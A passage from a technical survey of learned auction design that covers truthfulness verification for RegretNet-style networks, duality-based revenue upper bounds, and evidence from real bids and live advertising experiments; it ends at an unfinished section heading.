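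Under BIC, there is a way round this. Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction*, start from an auction in which no bidder can gain more than ε on average by misreporting. They convert it into an exactly BIC auction and lose revenue of at most order k√ε, where k is the number of bidders and values lie between 0 and 1. Their method builds on replica-surrogate matching, which works as follows for each bidder:

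1. The seller draws random types from the bidder's distribution and adds her reported type to them. These are the replicas.
2. The seller draws a second set of types from the same distribution, called surrogates.
3. A program matches replicas to surrogates so that the replicas' total utility from bidding as their surrogates is as high as possible.
4. The bidder takes part in the original auction under the type of her surrogate.

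The matching makes any profitable misreport on the bidder's behalf, and extra payments stop her from manipulating the matching itself. Because the surrogates come from her own distribution, her rivals on average face the same competition as before.

Step 3 is difficult because each utility is an average over the rivals' values, which can take exponential time to compute exactly. If it is estimated from samples instead, even a tiny error can make the auction untruthful again. Cai and colleagues avoid the estimates by building on a Bernoulli factory, a technique that uses flips of a coin with unknown bias to simulate a coin whose bias is a chosen function of that bias. The conversion runs in time polynomial in the number of types, but that number grows exponentially with the number of items if the items' values are independent.

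The resulting auction is only BIC, but RegretNet is meant to approximate DSIC, which is a stronger condition. No comparable conversion is known for DSIC. In 2018, Gonczarowski and Weinberg listed as open problems whether a nearly DSIC auction can earn much more than every exactly DSIC one, and whether a seller can make a nearly DSIC auction exactly DSIC without losing much revenue. Rahme and colleagues called the extension to several bidders a major open problem.

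Every nearly DSIC auction is also nearly BIC, so its revenue cannot exceed the BIC optimum by much. If the best BIC auction is itself DSIC, as with one item and independent values, then a nearly DSIC auction cannot earn much more than the best DSIC auction. Yao showed that with several items the BIC optimum can be strictly higher than the DSIC optimum. An auction with tiny regret might then earn more than any DSIC auction by an amount that does not shrink with its regret.

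### Exact verification of small networks

Curry and colleagues were the first to compute a learned auction's regret exactly, using integer programming. Their networks use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A yes-or-no variable for each unit records which case applies. Once these variables are fixed, the network's output is linear in the bids. A solver can therefore find a bidder's best misreport on a given profile and prove that no other is better.

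Curry and colleagues had to change RegretNet's design to fit this method. They replaced the softmax function, which turns scores into allocation probabilities, with a piecewise linear alternative called sparsemax. Payments were harder to adapt because RegretNet calculates them by multiplying a fraction by the value of what the bidder gets, and both depend on her report. They could either keep the product and use a slower solver, or let the network output payments directly and penalise it during training for charging too much. With the second option, payments violated individual rationality in fewer than 6% of profiles on average, and by very small amounts.

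The results below are for uniform values. For two bidders, they refer to the first bidder.

| Setting | Payment rule | Average solving time per profile | Regret from gradient search | Exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Fraction of value | 7.2 seconds | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Direct, with penalty | 0.03 seconds | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Fraction of value | 5.8 seconds | 0.008 | 0.013 |
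| 2 bidders, 2 items | Direct, with penalty | 5.5 seconds | 0.006 | 0.011 |

Gradient search found about half to four-fifths of the exact regret, even with only two items. The averages also hide large differences between profiles, and on a few a bidder could gain about 0.1 by misreporting.

Solving time depends mainly on network size. These networks had one or two hidden layers of 128 units, so the solver faced up to 256 yes-or-no variables, and in the worst case each extra unit doubles the number of cases. Curry and colleagues reduced the number of variables by training units to stay on or off for every possible report, which cut the solving time for one bidder from 26 seconds to 7. Adding items still slowed the solver considerably. With two bidders and three items, one certificate took 161 seconds on average, so certifying both bidders on the usual 10,000 test profiles would take about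 37 days on the same desktop processor. The largest auction they tried had three bidders and three items.

The verifiable networks were also worse auctions. With two bidders and two items, their exact regret was at least 0.011, about forty times the regret measured for RegretNet by You et al. Curry et al. could not tell whether the changes to the design or the training settings were responsible.

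Each certificate covers only one profile of true values, so it does not prove that the auction is DSIC. But certified profiles make the average regret an ordinary statistical estimate. With 1,000 of them and a standard deviation of 0.015, the average is accurate to within about 0.001. A gradient search cannot provide such an estimate, because drawing more profiles does not correct its bias.

For a single item, a solver can check all bid profiles at once, because it only has to search for winners who would lose the item by bidding higher. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* uses this test, but the test still requires allocation networks that the paper calls "tiny".

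Kong and colleagues break the internal signals of a trained CITransNet into 512 features, strengthen or weaken one feature at a time, and measure how revenue, allocations and regret change. This can help locate which parts of a network affect the incentive to misreport, but they do not try to verify that the auction is truthful. The regret figures still come from a numerical search, so they too can understate the true regret.

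### Testing an auction from the outside

Bidders and regulators usually cannot inspect the network and can only submit bids and observe the outcomes. Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, ask how many such queries it takes to detect an untruthful auction. They assume that a single number describes each bidder's value and that bids come from a finite list.

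One test picks a bidder and her rivals' bids at random, then compares what she gets at two of her possible bids. If she gets less at the higher bid, the auction is not truthful. An auction is ε-far from truthful if making it truthful would require changing its outcome on at least a share ε of all bid profiles. Up to logarithmic factors, k/ε queries are enough to detect such an auction with k bidders, and no test can do substantially better. A version that also checks payments needs about the same number.

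Detecting a single violation takes far more queries than detecting violations that affect 1% of profiles. Even if each of k bidders has only two possible bids, the number of queries needed is proportional to 2^k. For 20 bidders, that is about a million queries, compared with about 2,000 for the 1% case, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This measure counts wrong outcomes, whereas regret measures how much bidders could gain by misreporting. An auction that slightly overcharges everyone is far from truthful by this count, even if its regret is tiny. An auction that offers a huge gain from misreporting on one profile in a million counts as almost truthful, and a test of this kind would probably miss the flaw.

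## Upper bounds on revenue when the optimum is unknown

For two additive bidders and two items with values uniform on [0,1], the optimal revenue is unknown but lies in a narrow range. GemNet's truthful auction earns 0.876, which is a lower bound on the optimum, and a proof that no truthful auction can earn more than some amount gives an upper bound. Any truthful auction falls short of the optimum by at most this upper bound minus its own revenue.

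The simplest upper bound on revenue is the total value that the auction can create, which is 1.333 here. This bound is far too loose because it includes the information rent that bidders keep, so a better bound has to use the truth-telling constraints.

### Turning truth-telling constraints into a ceiling

Suppose one bidder values a single item at 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be her chances of getting the item when she reports each value, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ her payments. Any truthful auction satisfies these three conditions:

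- With value 3, she does not gain by reporting 2: 3x₃ − p₃ ≥ 3x₂ − p₂.
- With value 2, she does not gain by reporting 1: 2x₂ − p₂ ≥ 2x₁ − p₁.
- With value 1, she does not gain by staying out: x₁ − p₁ ≥ 0.

Move everything in each condition to the left-hand side, multiply the three results by 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and add them to the revenue (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3. This cannot lower the total, because each added term is at least zero. All the payments cancel, leaving

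revenue ≤ (3x₃ + x₂ − x₁)/3.

The right-hand side is largest when the bidder gets the item at values 2 and 3 but not at 1, which gives 4/3. A price of 2 earns exactly 4/3, so it is optimal. The coefficients 3, 1 and −1 are the virtual values of this distribution.

In *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design*, Cai, Devanur and Weinberg (2018) extend this calculation to several bidders and items by treating the multipliers as a flow. In the example, 1/3 of a unit enters at each value, equal to that value's probability. The 1/3 at value 3 flows to value 2, 2/3 flows from value 2 to value 1, and the whole unit leaves the network from value 1. The payments cancel because the flow into each value equals the flow out. If the two differed at any value, a payment would remain in the bound, and the bound would be infinite because nothing else limits that payment.

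With several items, a bidder's type t lists her value for each item. Let λ(t′, t) be the flow from type t′ to type t, which is the multiplier on the condition that t′ does not gain by reporting t. If f(t) is the probability of type t, its virtual value for item j is

t_j − (1/f(t)) × Σ λ(t′, t)(t′_j − t_j),

where the sum runs over all other types t′. Flow from types with higher values lowers the virtual value, because selling to t forces the seller to leave more rent to those types. To get the ceiling, take the highest virtual value among the bidders for each item, or zero if they are all negative, add these up over the items, and average over all value profiles.

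Every flow gives a valid upper bound on revenue, but some bounds are much tighter than others. The table compares three flows for one additive bidder and two items, each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability.

| Flow | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Every type sends its flow straight out | 3.00 |
| Every type sends its flow to (1,1), which sends it out | 2.50 |
| (2,2) splits its flow between (1,2) and (2,1), which pass everything to (1,1), which sends it out | 2.25 |

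The first flow does not account for misreports, and its upper bound is the total value. The third flow's upper bound equals the revenue from selling the two items as a bundle for 3, so that auction is optimal. Cai and colleagues prove that when bidders have finitely many types, the lowest upper bound from any flow always equals the optimal revenue.

Sometimes the best flow runs in both directions. If the values 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, sending all flow downwards gives virtual values of 1/3, −1 and 3 and a ceiling of 1.1. To earn that much, the seller would have to sell to a buyer with value 1 or 3 but not 2, which no truthful auction can do. Myerson's ironing corresponds to sending an extra 0.114 of flow from 1 up to 2 and back, which brings both virtual values to 1/7 and lowers the ceiling to 1.0. The seller can earn this by setting a price of 1.

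The flows of Cai and colleagues use the BIC conditions, which average over the rivals' values. An upper bound for DSIC auctions can use a separate flow for each profile of the rivals' values, so it is at least as tight. But it does not apply to auctions that are only BIC, which may earn more.

Cai and colleagues also construct an explicit flow for any number of items. With one bidder, they group types by favourite item, the one the bidder values most, and let flow run only towards lower values of that item. The favourite item then counts at Myerson's virtual value, and every other item at its full value. For two uniform items this gives an upper bound of 0.75, compared with an optimum of 0.549 and a total value of 1. With two bidders, a bidder's favourite is the item on which her value exceeds her rival's by the most, and the bound for two uniform items is about 1.071. This is much tighter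 than 1.333 but still 22% above GemNet's revenue.

### A network that can output only valid flows

Finding the best flow is a linear program that quickly becomes very large. With two items and 50 levels per value, each of two bidders has 2,500 types. A flow between every pair of a bidder's types, for every type of the rival, requires about 31 billion multipliers across both bidders. The flow must also balance exactly, because even a slight imbalance invalidates the bound.

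Jiang and colleagues train a neural network whose output is always a balanced flow:

1. The network reads the rivals' values. For each type of the bidder, it outputs the share of flow that goes to every other type and the share that leaves.
2. The program calculates the total flow through each type by solving μ = ν + Πᵀμ, where μ lists the total flows, ν the probabilities that enter, and Π the shares. A small minimum on the share that leaves ensures that there is exactly one solution.
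3. The program computes the virtual values and the ceiling, and adjusts the network to lower the ceiling.

Even an untrained network gives a valid upper bound on revenue. Poor training can only loosen the bound, whereas poor training of RegretNet can produce a revenue figure that no truthful auction could match. Training uses random value profiles, but the final calculation covers the whole grid, so the bound has no sampling error.

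Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on Yao's solved auctions with two items and two possible values for each item. In seven versions, with two to eight bidders, the upper bound equalled the optimal revenue to four decimal places. These problems are small, since each bidder has only four types. The explicit auctions of Liu and colleagues now allow harder tests, because they cover any number of items, and a bidder with ten items has 1,024 types. But Liu and colleagues' hardness result for two items holds even when an error of a specified size is allowed, so an efficient program is unlikely to find the best flow in every case.

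### From a grid to continuous values

A flow needs a finite list of types, so Jiang and colleagues round each value up to the next grid level. With one item, rounding up cannot lower the optimal revenue, so an upper bound for the rounded values would also hold for the original ones. With several items, optimal revenue can fall when values rise, so a bound for the rounded values may not hold for the original ones.

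For uniform values, they solve the problem by "lifting" the flow from the grid to the continuous values. Each value sends its flow to the value at the same position in the target cell. If the grid flow runs from 0.7 to 0.6, for example, then 0.67 sends its flow to 0.57. The distance is the same as on the grid, so the deduction from the virtual value is also the same. If w is the grid level above a value v, then

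virtual value at v = (virtual value at w) − (w − v).

In the earlier example with one bidder, one item and ten levels, the optimum on the grid was 0.30 and the true optimum is 0.25. Lifting lowers the virtual value by an average of 0.05 within each cell, and the bidder gets the item in half of the cells, so the upper bound falls from 0.30 to 0.275. The table gives the results for two bidders and two items.

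| Levels per value | Ceiling for rounded values | Ceiling for continuous values, after lifting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.563 | 1.186 |
| 4 | 1.228 | 1.042 |
| 8 | 1.058 | 0.960 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| 25 | 0.943 | 0.912 |
| 50 | 0.908 | 0.892 |

Even a grid that records only whether each value is above or below 1/2 gives a better ceiling than the total value.

### How much of the remaining gap is slack

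The optimal revenue is at most 0.892, so GemNet's revenue of 0.876 is within 1.8% of the optimum. For three bidders and two items, the upper bound is 1.120 and GemNet's revenue is 1.079, which is within 3.7% of the optimum.

These percentages are easier to interpret alongside the revenue of a simple auction, item-wise Myerson. With two bidders, it earns 0.833, and no DSIC auction can improve on that by more than 0.059. GemNet improves on it by 0.043, which is at least 73% of the possible improvement. With three bidders, item-wise Myerson earns 1.0625, or 95% of the upper bound. GemNet adds 0.0165 out of at most 0.0575, so we can be sure only that it captures at least 29% of the possible improvement.

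Some of the 1.8% gap between GemNet's revenue and the upper bound must come from the grid. Jiang and colleagues measured the error the grid adds to the bound with one bidder and two uniform items, where the optimum is 0.549. Their bound was 0.558 with 50 levels (1.6% too high) and 0.552 with 200 levels (0.6% too high). If the bound for two bidders is also 1.6% too high at 50 levels, the optimum is about 0.878, and the grid accounts for most of the gap.

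A rough formula supports this. For one item sold with Myerson's auction, lifting from a grid with K levels leaves a slack of about the probability of sale divided by 2K. The table doubles this for two items.

| Bidders | Levels | Estimated slack from the grid | Ceiling minus best known revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.018 | 0.041 |

The best known revenue for one bidder is the exact optimum. For two bidders, the grid alone could account for almost the whole gap. For three, the grid accounts for less than half, and the rest could come from an imperfectly trained flow, from GemNet, or from both. Jiang and colleagues give the number of levels for three bidders as 50 in one place and 35 in another. With 35, the grid's estimated effect would be 0.025, still well below the gap of 0.041.

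One can also extrapolate the ceilings for two bidders to an infinitely fine grid, assuming that the slack shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of levels. The figures for 8 and 50 levels give a limit of 0.879. Those for 25 and 50 levels give 0.872, which is impossible because GemNet earns more. The extrapolation could therefore be off by about 0.01, and it does not prove an upper bound. A ceiling computed with 200 levels would be better evidence, but each bidder would then have 40,000 types.

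A test on the two-bidder case that Okada and Mikami solved would also help. They avoid the grid by constructing a dual solution for continuous values by hand, and the upper bound it gives equals their auction's revenue. By the same rough formula, a 50-level grid for values uniform on [10,11] would give an upper bound about 0.02 too high, which is as much as the optimal auction gains over bundled Myerson. The test would therefore need a finer grid to distinguish the optimal auction from bundled Myerson.

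### When reported revenue exceeds the ceiling

Jiang and colleagues list RegretNet's revenue for two bidders and two items as 0.908, with regret of 0.001. That revenue is 0.016 above the ceiling for DSIC auctions, so the network is not truthful. Showing this does not require finding a profitable misreport, as an audit of regret would. It does require lifting, because the ceiling for rounded values was also 0.908, which RegretNet's revenue does not exceed.

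One trained network's revenue of 0.908 exceeds the ceiling, but the original RegretNet figure of 0.878 does not, so the ceiling does not show that every network trained by this method overstates its revenue. It is also unclear which network earned 0.908, because the GemNet paper gives the same figure for the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer.

A revenue figure below the upper bound can still be more than any truthful auction can earn. The original figure of 0.878 lies between GemNet's revenue and the upper bound, so it is unknown whether a truthful auction can earn that much. With three bidders, RegretNet's revenue of 1.111 is just below the upper bound of 1.120. If the grid alone makes that bound 0.018 too high, the true optimum is less than 1.111, but nobody has proved this.

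The flow also explains how a regret of 0.001 can inflate revenue by 0.016. If a type can gain by misreporting, the bound on revenue rises by that gain times the flow on the violated condition. For one item with 50 levels, the flows between neighbouring values add up to about 25. An average gain of 0.00065 from reporting one level lower could therefore allow 0.016 of extra revenue.

### Values that are not uniform

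Lifting gives a simple bound for uniform values because all cells have the same probability. For other distributions, the upper bound for rounded values needs a correction before it applies to continuous values. Jiang and colleagues prove that a sufficient correction is the product of the number of items, the width of a grid cell, and the average flow that a type receives from other types relative to its own probability. If this last factor differs between bidders, the correction uses the largest value.

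A finer grid has narrower cells, but flow that moves one level at a time must then pass through more types. For one bidder and one item, with the value drawn from the Beta(1,2) distribution (density 2(1 − v) on [0,1]), the correction for Myerson's flow approaches the bidder's average value, 1/3, as the grid becomes finer. The optimal revenue is only 0.148, and the corrected upper bound is looser than the average value, which is itself an upper bound on revenue.

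Jiang and colleagues prove that the correction shrinks to zero as the grid becomes finer, provided the minimum share of flow leaving each type stays fixed. But they lower this minimum to five in a million during training. At that value, their general upper bound on the correction is about 16,000 for two bidders, two items and 50 levels. The actual correction may be far smaller, but they do not report it.

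For Beta(1,2) values, the reported upper bounds on revenue apply only to the problem with rounded values. The bound is 0.588 for two bidders and two items, where GemNet earns 0.558, and 0.760 for three bidders, where it earns 0.733. GemNet's revenue is 5.1% and 3.6% below these bounds, but its gap from the optimum with continuous values could be larger.

### A ceiling for correlated bidders

The upper bounds of Jiang and colleagues assume that different bidders' values are independent. If values are correlated, each bid gives the seller information about the other bidders' values, and even a single item becomes difficult to sell optimally. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* notes that an efficient algorithm can come as close as desired to the best auction without lotteries when there are two bidders, but that with three or more the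 problem is NP-hard even to approximate. The paper therefore compares auctions' revenue with an upper bound that is easy to calculate.

When the other bidders' bids are held constant, a truthful auction without lotteries offers the remaining bidder a fixed price. If a higher price would earn more from her, the seller can charge it without making the auction untruthful. Her marginal profit at a given value is the extra revenue the seller can earn from her by also selling at that value, allowing for any such price increase. The greedy allocation gives the item to the bidder with the highest marginal profit on every profile, and the average of that profit is an upper bound on revenue.

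The greedy allocation is usually not truthful, so its revenue is unattainable. In the following example, bidder 1 values the item at 1 or 2, and bidder 2 values it at 3 or 6.

| Values of bidders 1 and 2 | Probability | Greedy winner | Contribution to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 40% | Bidder 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 6 | 40% | Bidder 2 | 2.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 20% | Bidder 2 | 0.6 |

In the first row, bidder 2 has no marginal profit. When bidder 1 bids 1, prices of 3 and 6 for bidder 2 both earn 2.4, so selling to her when her value is 3 adds no revenue. Bidder 1 does have a marginal profit there, because lowering her price from 2 to 1 when bidder 2 bids 3 raises revenue from 0.4 to 0.6.

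The upper bound is 3.2. To earn that much, the seller would have to let bidder 1 win with a bid of 1 but lose with a bid of 2 when her rival bids 3. Bidder 1 would then bid 1 when her value is 2, so the auction would not be truthful. A truthful auction can earn at most 3.0, for example by always offering the item to bidder 2 for 3, so the upper bound is 6.7% too high.

The upper bound was much tighter in the paper's experiments. With two bidders, the verified network, trained to imitate the greedy allocation, fell short of the bound by an average of 0.26%, compared with 2.7% for the truthful RegretNet. These averages cover only 17 of the paper's 65 distributions.

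In those 17 cases, the optimal auction on a fine grid earned within about 0.15% of the upper bound, so the bound is at most about that much too high. Computing the grid auction was infeasible for more bidders, so the larger gap between the network's revenue and the bound with five bidders may come from a suboptimal network, a loose bound or both.

The paper estimates the upper bound from random profiles, with a standard error of about 0.001 for each distribution, or 0.2% of revenue. In three of the 17 cases, the truthful network's revenue appears to exceed the bound, which can only be due to sampling error. If the errors are independent, the average gap of 0.26% has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. The tenfold advantage over RegretNet is far too large to be sampling error, but sampling error could determine the ranking of two methods that both come within 0.2% of the bound.

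The paper's adversarial distributions came from two searches for cases where the ceiling would be a poor guide:

- One search repeatedly altered ten random distributions so that the greedy winner differed more often from the winner in the optimal grid auction. The two still agreed on at least 96.5% of profiles, and the network's largest gap rose only from 1.3% to 2.1%.
- Another search looked for distributions where greedy revenue was far above that of a simple truthful auction. It found two, with ceilings of 0.440 and 0.468. The network earned 0.444 and 0.463, with standard errors of 0.003.

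A fixed ceiling can help identify why a learner falls short on revenue. One older design is truthful by construction because each bidder's priority depends only on her own bid and never falls as the bid rises. With five bidders and RegretNet's training method, it earned 19% less than the ceiling. With larger networks trained to imitate the greedy allocation, the gap fell to 3.3%, so most of the lost revenue was due to the training and network size, not the restriction on priorities. But Myerson's auction, applied as if the bidders were independent, had a gap of only 2.4%.

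The greedy upper bound extends to auctions of several identical items where each bidder wants only one. In that case, the bound is the sum of the highest marginal profits. With two items and three to five bidders, the network's revenue was within 0.67% of the bound on average. Charging every winner the higher of the third-highest bid and the best reserve price came within 5.1%.

Like the flow ceilings, the greedy ceiling depends on the participation rule. It assumes that no truthful bidder ever loses by taking part. In Myerson's example with side bets, the ceiling is 66⅔, but the seller collects 70.

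### Why constant-factor guarantees cannot rank learned auctions

Some simple auctions also provably earn at least a fixed fraction of the optimal revenue. For additive bidders with independent values, Cai and colleagues prove that the better of two simple auctions earns at least 1/8 of the optimal BIC revenue, up from 1/69 in earlier work, for any number of bidders and items. One is item-wise Myerson, and the other charges each bidder an entry fee and then sells every item at the second-highest bid. For unit-demand bidders, they prove that posted prices earn at least 1/24, up from 1/30. Both proofs compare the simple auction with the upper bound from the explicit flow based on favourite items.

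Such a theorem caps the optimum at eight times the simple auction's revenue. For two bidders and two uniform items, item-wise Myerson alone earns 0.833, so this cap is at least 6.67, five times the total value of the items. Cai and colleagues advise reading such ratios qualitatively. If one simple auction has a constant-factor guarantee and another does not, the first may be the safer choice, but a seller should not be satisfied with an eighth of the possible revenue.

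*Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (Jin and Lu, 2026) improves the guarantee for a single unit-demand buyer. It studies a rule that prices each item at the value where its ironed virtual value reaches a common threshold, and proves that the rule earns at least 1/3 of the ceiling from the explicit flow. The previous best guarantee, 1/4, had stood for nearly fifteen years. Earlier proofs compared the rule with Myerson's auction for a related single-item problem, and then compared that auction with the ceiling. Each comparison can lose a factor of two, but their worst cases differ, so comparing the rule directly with the ceiling gives a better guarantee.

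Jin and Lu also show that 1/3 is the largest fraction of this ceiling that their pricing rule can guarantee. The rule's worst-case fraction of the true optimum is between 1/3 and 1/2. Proving a guarantee above 1/3 would probably require a tighter ceiling or a new method, because the standard approach cannot do better for a large class of item prices.

An auction can earn far more than its worst-case guarantee. Suppose a unit-demand buyer has values uniform on [0,1] for each of two items. The explicit flow gives an upper bound of 1/2 on revenue. Jin and Lu set the threshold at a third of this bound, or 1/6, which means a price of 7/12 for each item. The theorem guarantees revenue of 0.167, but these prices earn 0.3848, and the optimum is 0.3849.

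Learned auctions usually differ by a few per cent on a particular distribution, so guarantees of 1/3 or 1/8 are far too loose to distinguish them. The explicit flow can give an upper bound for a particular distribution at any size, but the bound becomes looser as the number of items grows, because it counts all but one of them at full value. For one additive bidder and ten uniform items, the bound is 4.91, compared with a total value of 5. RochetNet's revenue of 3.459 and the 3.457 from selling all ten items as a bundle are both 70% of that bound.

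## Evidence from real bids and live auctions

The optimal revenues and upper bounds so far are for value distributions that researchers chose. In a real auction, the seller sees bids instead of values, and may not see every bid. The items also usually differ from one sale to the next. Nobody knows the true distribution of values, so the optimal revenue is unknown even for a single item, where Myerson's formula would give it if the distribution were known.

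### Inferring values from bids

In a second-price auction, bidders do best by bidding their true values, so the seller can treat each bid as a value. To choose a reserve price, the seller needs only the two highest bids from each auction. If these are 80 and 50, a reserve of 40 earns 50, a reserve of 60 earns 60 and a reserve of 90 earns nothing, whatever the other bids are. *Scalable Optimal Online Auctions* (Coey, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) therefore computes the most profitable reserve from the top two bids in past auctions, without estimating the whole distribution of values. The method allows bidders' values to be correlated. In the paper's simulations, it was faster than estimating the full distribution, and more accurate when values were not independent.

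In a first-price auction bidders bid less than their values, so the seller has to work backwards. Suppose n bidders share one value distribution, and let G(b) be the probability that a bid is at most b, with density g(b). A bidder with value v who bids b gains v − b if all her rivals bid less, which happens with probability G(b)^(n−1). Setting the derivative of her expected gain to zero gives

v = b + G(b)/((n − 1)g(b)).

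The seller can estimate everything on the right-hand side of the formula from the bids and the number of bidders. In *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) proved that if values are private and independent, these data determine the value distribution without any assumption about its shape. The textbook chapter *Structural Models of Auctions* describes their method in two steps. The analyst first estimates G from the share of bids below each level and g from a smoothed histogram, then uses the formula to turn each bid into an estimated value. For example, with two bidders and values uniform on [0,1], each bidder bids half their value in equilibrium. Bids are therefore uniform on [0, 1/2], so G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, and the formula correctly gives v = 2b.

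The formula assumes that bidders play the equilibrium. Suppose they bid 60% of their values instead, perhaps because they overestimate the competition. The seller still doubles every bid, so the estimated values are 20% too high. The table shows what happens if the seller then switches to a second-price auction with the reserve that looks best based on those estimates.

| Bid as a share of value | Estimated values uniform on | Learned reserve | Estimated optimal revenue | Actual revenue with that reserve |
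|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | [0, 0.8] | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.408 |
| 50% | [0, 1] | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 60% | [0, 1.2] | 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.405 |

In the last row, the auction earns 2.7% less than the true optimum of 0.417 but appears to earn 19% less than the estimated optimum. In the first row, it appears to earn 22% more than the estimated optimum. The estimated optimum changes in proportion to the error, while actual revenue hardly changes. If the seller only simulated the auction on the estimated values, the revenue gap would appear to be zero in all three rows.

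### Values hidden by past reserves

Suppose a seller has always offered an item to one buyer at a time for 100, and 60% of buyers refused, so average revenue was 40 per buyer. If those who refused would all have paid 90, a price of 90 would have raised average revenue to 90. If they would have paid only 10, a price of 90 would have lowered it to 36. The seller cannot tell which is true from more sales at 100. Trying lower prices, as with pricing queries, could provide the answer, but this is impossible for a seller who has only an archive of past sales.

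Marla, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids*, study this problem for second-price auctions in which all bidders share one MHR distribution. The seller knows how many bidders faced the lowest past reserve, how many of them did not bid, and what the others bid. There are two situations in which these data determine the best reserve:

- Revenue is not yet falling at the lowest past reserve. The best reserve then lies among the visible bids.
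- The share of hidden values is as large as the MHR condition allows. If the hazard rate just above a reserve of 1 is 1, for example, it cannot be higher below the reserve, so at most 63% of values can be hidden. If exactly 63% are, the hazard rate must be 1 all the way down, and the whole distribution follows.

Distributions that fit the data equally well can have different best reserves. In that case, Marla and colleagues choose the reserve that minimises the largest possible loss. For a given number of bidders and a given past reserve, this choice depends only on the share of hidden values and the hazard rate just above the past reserve. The chosen reserve is always lower than the past reserve, so keeping the past reserve gives a larger worst-case loss.

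Collecting more bids at the old reserves cannot remove all of that possible loss. For Palm Pilot handheld computers on eBay, Marla and colleagues estimate this unavoidable worst-case loss at 0.14% of the optimal revenue when the lowest past reserve is $150, and 5.3% when it is $240. With N bidders, the additional loss from estimation shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/5), which is slower than the usual 1/√N because the seller has to estimate a density at the edge of the visible data.

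### Items that differ

Many sellers never sell the same item twice, so bids from their different auctions are not directly comparable. *Counterfactual Revenues in Ascending Auctions* (2026) makes them comparable by using a regression to remove the effect of recorded item characteristics. This works only if the records include the characteristics that matter.

Foster and Ødegaard (2026), in *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models*, instead use the written descriptions from 65,788 auctions on Bring a Trailer, an American site for used vehicles. A language model condenses each listing into 64 numbers, and a simple formula turns these into an estimate of the upper part of the value distribution. They train the language model on half of the auctions to make the observed bids as likely as possible. They then freeze it and estimate the formula on the other half, so that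 they don't measure the uncertainty in the reserve on the same auctions they used to train the model.

Foster and Ødegaard treat only some bids as bidders' values. They discard the highest bid because the winner stops bidding when her rivals do. They keep the second-highest and a run of lower ones, provided that each bidder made her last bid within five hours of the close and had a real chance to raise it. Their method also does not require knowing how many people considered bidding. The average auction had about 13 bidders, but the median listing had 681 people watching it. Given the kth-highest value, the values above it behave like independent draws from the distribution above that point, however many people considered bidding.

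That upper part is enough to set a reserve. A seller who values the car at v₀ should set r = v₀ + (1 − F(r))/f(r), and the unknown share of people in the upper part cancels from the fraction. Foster and Ødegaard assume that the fraction is a straight line, ψ + ξr, which gives

r = (v₀ + ψ)/(1 − ξ).

If v₀ is $30,000, ψ is $2,000 and ξ is 0.2, the reserve is $40,000.

For the second half of the auctions, Foster and Ødegaard calculate that lower reserves would have turned $266.7 million of unsuccessful final bids into automatic sales, while higher reserves elsewhere would have lost $101.0 million. The net gain is 14.6% of the $1.134 billion that the existing reserves brought in. Nobody has run these reserves live, and the figure probably overstates what sellers would gain. When a bid falls short of the reserve, the site puts the bidder in touch with the seller, and the data do not show how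 many of these cars sold privately. Sellers also keep any car that doesn't sell, and Foster and Ødegaard have to guess what it is worth to them, choosing values that match the observed sale rate.

### Live experiments

A live experiment avoids most of these assumptions, because real bidders respond to the new auction and pay real money. The best-known one took place in Yahoo's search advertising, where engineers used past bids to learn a reserve price for each keyword. Nedelec and colleagues describe it as the first large field experiment of its kind. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023) report in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* that revenue rose substantially after the new reserves replaced the old ones. They adapted Myerson's theory to search pages, where one auction sells several advertising positions.

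*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports an experiment at a major online publisher in which setting reserve prices raised revenue by 35% compared with having none. An earlier draft of the study, *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets* (Choi and Mela, 2018), found that advertisers raised their bids when reserves went up. The proposed explanation is that advertisers need a minimum number of views for a campaign, so when higher reserves make them lose some auctions, they bid more in the others. A seller who replayed old bids against a new reserve would miss this response. The later version reports that reserves set using a model with this minimum earn nine percentage points more than reserves set using a model without it.

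Learned neural auctions have also run live. *Deterministic-Allocation and Anonymous Joint Advertising in E-commerce Platforms* (2025) tested JTransNet on 40% of an online shopping platform's traffic for a month. Revenue was 1.87% higher than with the platform's previous joint auction, and the platform then adopted JTransNet fully. The network took less than 10 milliseconds per auction on average, which was fast enough for live use.

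These percentages measure the gain over whatever each platform did before, so, like any comparison with a rival auction, they do not bound the revenue gap. If bidders' values are uniform on [0,1], adding a reserve of 1/2 makes a second-price auction exactly optimal. The reserve raises revenue by 25% with two bidders but by only about 0.01% with ten, because competition among ten bidders already keeps the price high. JTransNet's gain of 1.87% could mean that the old auction was already good, or that the new one still misses a lot of revenue.

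The revenue gain can also shrink when a platform moves from a test to full use. If the same advertisers bid in both the test and control groups and have fixed budgets, an auction that charges more in one group leaves them less to spend in the other. The measured difference between the groups then exaggerates the gain.

A live experiment gives better evidence about the optimum if it tests several versions of the auction. The display-advertising study ended with a second field experiment, in which revenue tended to be highest near the reserves the study's model had predicted would be best. This is good evidence that the publisher had found roughly the best reserve, but a different kind of auction, such as one that treats advertisers differently, might still earn more.

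### Held-out bids and fitted simulations

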